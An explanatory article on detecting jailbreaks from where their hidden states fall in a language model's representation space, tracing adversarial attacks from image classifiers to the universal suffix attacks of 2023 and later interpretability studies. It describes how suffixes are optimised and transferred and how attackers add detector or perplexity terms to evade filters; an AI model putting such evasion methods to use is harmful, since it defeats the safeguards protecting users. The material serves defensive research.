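# Detecting jailbreak outputs by their position in a language model's representation space, and the link to adversarial suffix attacks

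## How hidden states can be sorted into safe and unsafe regions

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies turn these models into chatbots by training them further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Here, an aligned model is one with this further training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, using role-play or a pretext. Other jailbreaks use an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an optimisation program finds and the attacker appends to the request.

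A common safeguard is a filter, often itself a language model, that reads the prompt or the answer. Other research examines the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, which place each text at a point in a space of many dimensions. If safe texts gather in one part of that space and harmful texts in another, a text's position is evidence of whether it is safe or harmful. Several papers since 2024 report that jailbreaks instead land in or near the part that safe texts occupy. "Boundary intrusion" describes that finding but is not an established name. Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) come closest to that wording in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, where they write that unsafe completions "intrude into the safe manifold". In *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, which shares several authors with that paper, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) speak of entanglement when the clusters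 of safe and unsafe examples are poorly separated.

### From text to points

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A layer adds something to the vector it receives, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

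h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

where h(t, l) is the vector for token t after layer l. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from token t and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The vector h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t at layer l; many papers call it an activation or an internal representation. Its 4,096 numbers serve as coordinates, so every hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the representation space of that layer. Because attention reaches only backwards, the hidden state of a prompt's first word carries nothing about the rest, while that of the last token can carry information about the whole prompt.

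The same computation continues while the model answers. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, computes hidden states for it and picks the next. The text it generates is called the completion. Researchers can therefore measure either the hidden states of the prompt, which exist before the model generates any text, or those of the completion, which depend on the prompt and on everything generated so far. Because these hidden states differ, a finding about jailbreak prompts may not hold for jailbreak outputs.

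A prompt of fifty tokens has 1,600 hidden states in a 32-layer model, and a comparison between texts needs one vector for each text. Researchers obtain it by pooling. The simplest method is to keep only the last token at one layer, as Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, do at the final layer. Another is to average over tokens. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, averages over at most the first eight steps of the answer. In attention pooling, a small trained component learns how much weight each token should get. Borah and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues average over layers:

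h̃ = α₁h⁽¹⁾ + α₂h⁽²⁾ + … + α_L h⁽ᴸ⁾

The weights α are non-negative and add up to 1, and both research teams train them to push safe and unsafe examples apart. Distances between groups of examples in the resulting space therefore partly reflect that training.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (deference to a user's mistaken belief). The best pooling method and layer varied with the behaviour and the data.

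### From points to regions

To draw regions, researchers need labelled examples. They run harmless and harmful texts through the model, pool the hidden states and average each group. The average is the group's centroid. Write μ_S for the safe centroid and μ_U for the unsafe one. A nearest-centroid rule assigns a new text x to the group whose centroid is closer, and Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, express the comparison as a score:

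τ(x) = ‖x − μ_U‖ − ‖x − μ_S‖

The score is positive when x is closer to the safe centroid and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea using the angle between vectors instead of the distance.

The nearest-centroid rule depends only on the projection of the hidden state x onto the line joining the two centroids, because the term ‖x‖² cancels when we subtract one squared distance from the other. Moving x at right angles to that line therefore does not change its classification. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) notes the same equivalence, starting from a score along the difference of the two means and showing that a cut-off at the midpoint makes it nearest-centroid classification. A linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, also uses a single direction, but training may find a better one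 than the line between the means.

A centroid gives the middle of a group but not its extent. Safe examples may differ widely along one direction and hardly at all along another, so that a displacement of 2 is ordinary in the one and extraordinary in the other. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring in units of the group's own spread:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within the group and how the coordinates vary together. When the coordinates vary independently, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. The safe region is every point within some cut-off distance of the safe centroid. In two dimensions it is an ellipse, and Lin and colleagues draw such ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations. *TrajGuard* (Liu,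 Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits one region to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. It scores a hidden state by how much farther the state is from the benign centroid than from the malicious one, using squared distances. The model itself doesn't mark the edge of such a region, so the edge depends on the researcher's choice of examples, layer, pooling and cut-off.

### A worked example

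Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates. The safe centroid is at (0, 0), the unsafe centroid is at (5, 0), and safe examples have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful completion whose pooled hidden state lies at (0.6, 1.1). This point is √(0.6² + 1.1²) = 1.25 from the safe centroid and √(4.4² + 1.1²) = 4.54 from the unsafe centroid, so the nearest-centroid rule classifies the completion as safe. Taking the spread into account does not help, because if the safe examples follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 46 per cent of them lie farther from the safe centroid than this harmful completion does.

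We can add a third coordinate on which the safe examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the unsafe centroid is also at 0. The jailbreak completion has the value 3 on this coordinate, so it is six standard deviations from the safe mean.

| | Two coordinates | Three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the safe centroid | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Distance from the unsafe centroid | 4.54 | 5.44 |
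| Nearest-centroid verdict | safe | safe |
| Mahalanobis distance from the safe centroid | 1.25 | 6.13 |

Fewer than one safe example in twenty million would have a Mahalanobis distance of 6.13 or more, so a detector that uses this distance flags the completion. The nearest-centroid rule still classifies it as safe, because the two centroids do not differ on the new coordinate. Adding an informative coordinate therefore helps only if the detector's rule uses it.

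Measuring distance across all coordinates at once can miss an example that is unusual on only one. With 4,096 independent coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of safe examples averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A deviation of six standard deviations on one coordinate adds only 36, which is well within the normal variation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the related point that only a few dimensions help to recognise inputs that differ from a model's training data, and that familiar examples alone generally do not reveal which ones.

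### The limit of position

The central difficulty, as the two-coordinate version of the example shows, is that no rule using only an output's position in that space can distinguish a jailbreak inside the safe region from a safe output. A stricter cut-off would reject the jailbreak, but also every safe example at least as far out. Earlier research on image classifiers called this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes unfamiliar inputs whose features coincide with those of normal inputs, so that their distances to every class centroid are also the same. The explanation of jailbreaks is therefore at odds with their detection, because a detector using the same coordinates becomes less effective as jailbreak outputs blend in more completely with safe ones. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that advanced jailbreaks might evade their own metric by collapsing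 the geometric separation between safe and unsafe inputs.

When the clusters overlap, detection requires another coordinate, another layer, movement over time, or a label from another source. Another coordinate is often available, because published plots of overlapping clusters omit most coordinates. These plots usually use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points vary most. In Lin and colleagues' analysis of Llama-2-7B, the two plotted directions accounted for about half of the total variance.

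Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of token can change whether a harmful instruction lies nearer to harmless instructions or to other harmful ones. They studied harmful instructions that three models had wrongly accepted, comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the fixed template that follows it. At the end of the template, these instructions mostly lay nearer to harmless instructions that the model had accepted, although in Llama-2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. At the end of the instruction, they lay nearer to harmful instructions that the model had refused. They conclude that the template's last token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse, while the instruction's last token mainly encodes whether the request is harmful. If they are right, a jailbreak prompt may lie among harmless prompts at the final token because the model is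 about to accept both.

Whether a hidden state looks safe can also depend on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks that resemble harmless prompts at layer 5 and harmful ones at layer 15, though the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots. TrajGuard tracks how the hidden states move with each token of the completion. If they stay in a suspicious region, a language model reads the text and judges whether it is harmful. The geometric check alone wrongly stopped 18.4 per cent of harmless test requests, and adding the judge reduced this to 1.0 per cent.

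### Entering, leaving and drifting

Researchers have made three similar-sounding claims with different consequences for a detector. One is that jailbreaks enter the safe region. Jain and colleagues reported this for inputs, mostly in small models they trained on synthetic data, and Khanna and colleagues assert it for completions. Where this holds, distance from the safe centroid is of little use for detecting jailbreaks.

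A weaker claim is that jailbreaks leave the harmful region without reaching the safe one. Lin and colleagues describe successful attacks as moving towards the harmless prompts, and they measured how far on Llama-2-7B. Along the line between the two centres, harmful requests started 85.0 units from the harmless centre and 5.5 from the harmful centre. Successful suffix attacks moved them to 45.5 and 45.0, about halfway. Jailbreaks worded by a second language model went farther, to 28.9 and 61.5. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also places suffix attacks between the harmful and harmless clusters, with a visible gap on the harmless side. In models that take images as well as text, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds jailbreaks in a separate region from both refused and benign inputs. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) describes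 jailbreaks as moving outside a "safety boundary". Jailbreaks that fall in neither the harmful nor the safe region should be easier to detect than those that reach the safe one, because they are outliers from both groups.

Liu and colleagues claim that jailbreak answers drift towards the harmful region as the model writes them. They found that the hidden states often overlapped with the benign region at the end of the prompt, then moved away from it. The shift came almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. This result and Khanna and colleagues' claim that jailbreak completions sit among safe ones may both be right, because they concern different spaces. Liu and colleagues built their regions from instructions at selected layers, whereas Khanna and colleagues compared completions using a trained average over layers.

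*TERM* shows different families of jailbreak attacks scattered over several regions of Llama-3.1-8B's representation space, some of which overlap with benign inputs. The paper presents its plots only as qualitative evidence.

### Scores for models and verdicts on outputs

Some geometric measures score a whole model rather than individual outputs. AQI, from Borah and colleagues, and AVQI, from Khanna and colleagues, each take collections of safe and unsafe examples and return one number for how well the model separates them. An operator can use that number to rank two models, but not to decide whether to block a particular answer.

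When a detector judges single cases, its true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates depend on the cut-off score for flagging a case. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Revisiting JBShield* reports an AUROC of 0.994 for a detector called RTV, with a true-positive rate of 99.9 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At that setting, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would flag 50,000 of them.

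## Adversarial attacks from image classifiers to the universal suffixes of 2023

Before there were chatbots to attack, researchers were looking for attacks in the hidden states of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but misclassifies a second picture that looks the same to a person. The suffix attacks on chatbots and some of the detectors grew out of this research.

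### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such examples by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

The search is practical because a network's output varies smoothly with the pixel values. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and so shows how to adjust them all. The search succeeded for every network and image tested. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes found this way with a standard deviation of about 0.06 were enough to make a network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but about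 half were still classified correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the main cause is that networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear score multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image has thousands of pixels, so thousands of invisible shifts can add up to a large one. This reasoning gave Goodfellow and colleagues a fast attack that needs only one gradient:

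x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the classifier's error at x)

An adversarial example made for one network can also fool others, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues observed it even between networks trained on entirely different images, although the rates varied widely. Examples made for one small network caused 20.3 per cent errors in a slightly smaller one, while examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6 per cent errors in the larger. Random noise larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either. Goodfellow and colleagues see transfer as another consequence of linearity.

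Each of these changes was designed for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change v that would work on most images. Their program went through a set of images, and whenever adding v left an image's label unchanged, it added to v the smallest extra change that would push that image across the classifier's boundary. It then scaled v back to stay within a size limit. The resulting v altered no pixel by more than 10, in images whose brightest values are around 250. It changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. When they computed v on one network and tried it on another, it still changed 39 to 74 per cent of labels.

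Universal perturbations suggest that the boundaries around very different images have something in common, since a move in one direction crosses most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that most of the altered images received one of a few labels, and they suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Training a network further on altered images protected it only partly, since a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7.

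### Detecting adversarial images from hidden layers

Another possible defence was a second program that would recognise and reject adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has no access to the trained detector. Six of the ten performed much worse than researchers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them, because earlier tests had used weak attacks. One detector, a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of normal images.

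Another of the ten detectors is directly relevant to boundary intrusion. It measured how closely an image's hidden state in the last hidden layer resembled those of training images with the same label, on the assumption that adversarial images would resemble them less. Carlini and Wagner scored each test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, along with its adversarial version. In 80 per cent of cases the adversarial version scored higher, meaning that it was more typical of its wrong class than the original was of the correct one, so a detector that looks for outliers could not work.

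On handwritten digits the same detector did catch the strong attack, until Carlini and Wagner changed what the attack optimised:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

The term ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, and ℓ₂ falls to zero once the detector's score looks normal. The attack then fooled both the classifier and the detector, but it required a larger change to the image (3.81 instead of 2.05), which people could begin to notice. The same strategy defeated all ten detectors. The most resistant one added randomness to the classifier and forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but these were still invisible. Keeping the detector secret also gave little protection, because an attacker could train a similar one on other images and attack that.

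One detector worked only because the border pixels in its test images of handwritten digits are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tended to change them. On colour photographs, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacks and normal inputs. A clean separation between the two can therefore come from a quirk of the dataset, and the same is true of plots of jailbreaks. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any proposed detector on several datasets, reporting how many attacks it catches at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and showing that an attacker who knows about it still fails.

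A year later Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to this problem. They scored an image by its distance from the nearest class, using a centroid for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They calculated this distance at several layers and trained a small classifier to weight the results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the detector had an AUROC of 0.999 against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack it had 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier detector. When they trained the weights on the one-step attack alone, the AUROC was still 0.939 against Carlini and Wagner's attack but fell to 0.781 against the DeepFool attack.

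Such a detector relies on attacks landing far from normal data. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) explicitly assumes that adversarial perturbations typically push samples away from the natural data. Boundary intrusion moves them toward it, and Carlini and Wagner's 80 per cent result shows that image attacks can do this even when they aren't designed to.

Lee and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their detector, but only with what they call garbage images. They generated images from scratch to have the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance from a chosen class, which looked like random noise. Their full detector could still tell these from real photographs. They did not test the more realistic case of a recognisable photograph altered just enough to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial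 Detection* (2020) cites later work in which an attacker with full knowledge got past the Mahalanobis detector. It attributes the failures of distance-based detectors to overlap between the clusters of adversarial and normal examples.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that have changed a great deal but keep their original label. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it, but none once the attacker added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective. The attacker gave up nothing to evade it. The same images also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know only that a detector of this kind was in use. *Revisiting JBShield* has since applied the method to language models, using the Mahalanobis distance to flag jailbreak prompts.

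### The suffix attack of July 2023

These methods were not easy to apply to text. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter, but there is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient still gives a direction, but following it leads to points that don't correspond to any text. Automatic attacks on aligned chatbots had largely failed for this reason, and people wrote most jailbreaks by hand.

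Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a search that worked. They left the harmful request as it was and optimised only the suffix after it. They did not aim for a particular harmful answer, since many different answers would satisfy a request. They aimed for an opening in which the model agrees, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The quantity to minimise is

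L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

where x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y* is the agreeing opening. The more probable that opening is, the lower the loss L.

Because text is discrete, the program uses the gradient only to estimate which token replacements are likely to lower the loss. These estimates are rough, since the gradient is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on some of the candidates to measure their actual loss, keeps the best one, and repeats. Most of these techniques had already been published, and Zou and colleagues attribute their success to how they combined them.

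A suffix is universal if it works on many requests, including ones not used in the search. The 2023 search for such suffixes minimised the sum of the losses for several requests. A suffix is transferable if it also works on other models. Transferability matters because the search needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who cannot obtain a commercial chatbot's weights can search on open models instead and hope that the suffix also works on the chatbot.

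To test the attack, they built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to carry out. They counted an instruction as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgement to decide. With a separate search for each string, they made two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, produce 88 and 57 per cent of the strings they tried, respectively. For the universal attack, they optimised one suffix on 25 instructions and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98 per cent of these with Vicuna and 84 per cent with Llama 2, compared with 98 and 35 per cent for the best earlier method.

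They then used 388 instructions to test closed models against suffixes optimised on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco. The table gives the success rates.

| Closed model | No suffix | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

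People usually quote the last column, which favors the attacker because only one of several attempts has to work. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if the model complied in any of them.

The attack may have succeeded against GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on images transfer unusually well between a model and one trained to imitate it. They also found that newer models were harder to attack, and that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter inputs before they reached the model, which may have lowered the attack's success rate there. They expected little from such filters in the long run, because detectors for adversarial images had "universally failed". Companies have long since replaced the mid-2023 models that were tested. Zou and colleagues told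 the companies about the attack before publication and expected their printed examples to stop working.

### What the attack implies about hidden states

Adding a suffix of odd text to a request for instructions on building a weapon changes neither what the user is asking for nor the model's weights, yet the model switches from refusing to complying. A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from the final-layer hidden state of the last token in the prompt. If the likely opening of the response has changed from a refusal to an agreement, that hidden state must have changed too.

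The suffix cannot change the hidden states of the request, because it comes after the request and attention reaches only backwards. Only the hidden states of the suffix, the template tokens after it and the answer can differ. A detector could therefore read the same hidden state at the end of the original request as it would without the attack, if the end of the request could be located. But the attacker writes both the request and the suffix, and nothing marks the boundary between them.

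The loss L depends only on output tokens, so a suffix can move the last hidden state to any position from which the model is likely to agree. That position may be among the safe examples, since the model also tends to agree from the hidden states of harmless requests, but the objective does not require it. Lin and colleagues found that suffix attacks stopped about halfway to the harmless centre, which is consistent with moving the hidden state only as far as agreement requires.

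The objective has even less bearing on where the completion lies, because it covers only the opening words. The model produces the harmful rest without further guidance from the search. The success of suffix attacks is therefore not evidence for Khanna and colleagues' claim that jailbreak completions lie among safe ones.

The attackers of 2023 were unaware of any detector that reads hidden states. Of the three cases Carlini and Wagner describe, this is the easiest to defend against, and a high detection rate against these suffixes applies only to that case. An attacker with the model's weights could add a term for the detector to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with images, though the search would still be harder in text than in images.

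### Filtering by perplexity

The first response to the attack used the text alone. Suffixes from this search usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable a text is. The standard measure is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines for a text of n tokens as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ))

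If the model assigns each token in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity is 20, the same as if the model were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random strings have very high perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that perplexity alone raised too many false alarms, but that a classifier using both perplexity and text length caught most attacks without this problem. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple perplexity cut-off on five open models. They set it at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that all harmful requests without a suffix would pass. The filter caught nearly every suffix attack, and a second version, which checked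 the text in short windows, caught them all. However, the two versions also flagged 6 and 9 per cent of harmless instructions on average, and 11 and 15 per cent for Vicuna. The researchers judged that rejecting about one harmless request in ten would be untenable and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried the strategy that had defeated the image detectors, adding perplexity to the attack's objective, but this time it mostly failed. As the search put more weight on natural-looking text, the attack soon did worse than the plain harmful request with no suffix. At the highest weight before that point, nearly all the attacks passed the simple filter but only 20 per cent passed the windowed one, although a shorter suffix raised this to 32 per cent. The researchers call this a stark departure from the experience with images.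 They attribute it to the difficulty of searching through text, which made the attack require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, and they leave open whether better search methods would change the result.

Better attacks appeared within weeks. *AutoDAN* (2023) produced readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. By this measure the attacks looked more natural than most real messages, and the filter would have had to reject more than 90 per cent of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60 per cent. Handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-play, are also fluent, so the filter has little to detect. By 2024 attack designers were treating low perplexity as a standard requirement, according to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024).

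Later tests on newer models also found that perplexity filters catch gibberish attacks more reliably than readable ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related threat, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email that the model reads for its user. On Google's Gemini 1.5 models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested attack prompts on several models, including the open model Qwen3-14B and two available only through an online interface. A filter set to flag 1 per cent of real user prompts caught two-thirds of the successful natural-sounding attacks, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one to get through.

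Universal suffixes also remained effective against open models in 2025. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested 13 open models and found that suffixes could be universal, transfer between models and require little computation, while their perplexity overlapped with that of ordinary instructions. Filters tuned to catch the gibberish suffixes of 2023 were not sufficient against them. Looking natural gave the suffixes no advantage against a filter that judged the meaning of the model's output.

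## What researchers saw inside jailbroken models from 2024

The researchers who found the suffix attacks of 2023 judged them by the model's answers. Starting in 2024, other researchers compared the hidden states of jailbreak prompts with those of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. They broadly agree that a successful jailbreak moves the hidden state at the end of the prompt away from those of refused requests. They disagree about how close this hidden state comes to those of harmless prompts, and about whether different attacks work in the same way.

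### What safety training changes

Jain and colleagues first studied the training that teaches a model to refuse. In most of their experiments, they trained small models on artificial strings so that they could control exactly what counted as unsafe. Each string names a task and supplies the material for it. Only the combination can be unsafe, just as "design" is harmless in a request about a bicycle but not in one about a bomb. During safety training, the model learned to give a fixed null answer to unsafe combinations.

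They then took activations from the MLP part of each layer and averaged them over a span from the end of the input into the output. From these averages they computed the score τ, which is the distance to the unsafe centroid minus the distance to the safe one. For the harmful completion in the two-coordinate example above, τ is 4.54 − 1.25 = 3.29, which counts as safe. Adding the third coordinate lowers τ to 2.19, which still counts as safe.

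After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters farther apart. The same clusters appeared in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on a set of 500 instructions in ordinary language. In the small models, training also stretched the unsafe cluster along one direction, which accounted for nearly 62 per cent of that cluster's variance. In the safe cluster, the direction with the most variance accounted for 12 per cent.

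To see what produced the clusters, Jain and colleagues subtracted the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

This difference, ΔW, acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. Increasing ΔW beyond its trained size made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that ΔW contributes to refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

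ΔW had little effect on successful jailbreaks. The gap in average τ between attacked and safe inputs shrank as the attacks grew stronger. The strongest attack, which succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time against one of the trained models, narrowed the gap more than one that succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time.

This study gives the most direct support for the claim that jailbreaks enter the safe region, but its jailbreak results come only from the small models. The Llama experiments confirm the clusters but do not show where jailbreaks fall. The study's closest equivalent to an adversarial suffix is a set of optimised vectors appended to the input, which need not correspond to real tokens. The scores are also group averages, so two groups with similar scores may still be easy to tell apart.

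### The refusal direction and what suffixes do to it

Full-size chatbots also seem to rely heavily on one direction when they refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average hidden state from the other:

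r = μ_U − μ_S

Here μ_U and μ_S are the centroids of the harmful and harmless instructions, so r lies along the line that a nearest-centroid rule uses. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate r for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples as the refusal direction.

To test whether it causes refusal, they removed it from every hidden state x:

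x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Without this component they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues then tested how a suffix affects the hidden state's alignment with this direction in Qwen-1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refused, each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and r, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix,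 it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

The researchers traced the drop along the refusal direction to attention. Each layer's attention step consists of several units called heads, and the researchers picked the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed less to the refusal direction.

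The attacked prompts looked harmless when measured along r. They could still have been unusual in other directions, as the completion was in the three-coordinate example. The result also comes from only one suffix and one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a larger study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, which combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful instructions to test nearly 900,000 prompts on Gemma-2-2B. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the suffix to different later parts of the text. The attacks failed almost every time when they blocked attention to the template tokens just before the answer, but only occasionally when they blocked it elsewhere. In a second test, they copied the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same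 instruction, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last template token. Optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful instruction's share almost vanished in the upper layers. Suffixes that worked on more instructions contributed more. This supports reading the last token, since the suffix takes effect there. It also suggests that suffixes leave an unusual pattern of attention that handwritten jailbreaks don't share.

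They found that a suffix not only secures an agreeing opening but also affects what comes after it. Even when they supplied the opening themselves, blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens made most of the attacks fail.

Later research has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals resemble one another but differ from those for refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions has much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions can control refusal. A suffix that suppresses r may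 therefore leave other signs of refusal in place, though none of these experiments tests that.

### Whether attacks share one mechanism

If all jailbreaks changed the hidden state in the same way, a detector built from known attacks should also catch new ones. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for such a common change in four models, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. To measure the shift a jailbreak causes, they took the hidden state for each request with the jailbreak and subtracted the hidden state for the same request without it, both at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer.

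The shifts clustered by type of jailbreak when plotted in two dimensions. Optimised suffixes formed a cluster too, even though each was a different string of gibberish made for one request. In the two Vicuna models, related types, such as those that ask for an answer in a certain style, also lay near each other. The plots show only how the prompts moved, so they don't show whether jailbreaks end up in the safe region.

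Ball and colleagues next averaged the shifts for each type to get what they call a jailbreak vector. The published version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), covers seven models. In the four less resistant ones, the jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average pairwise cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. As a control, they built a vector from requests translated into Italian, since translation did not work as a jailbreak. This vector was much less similar to the others.

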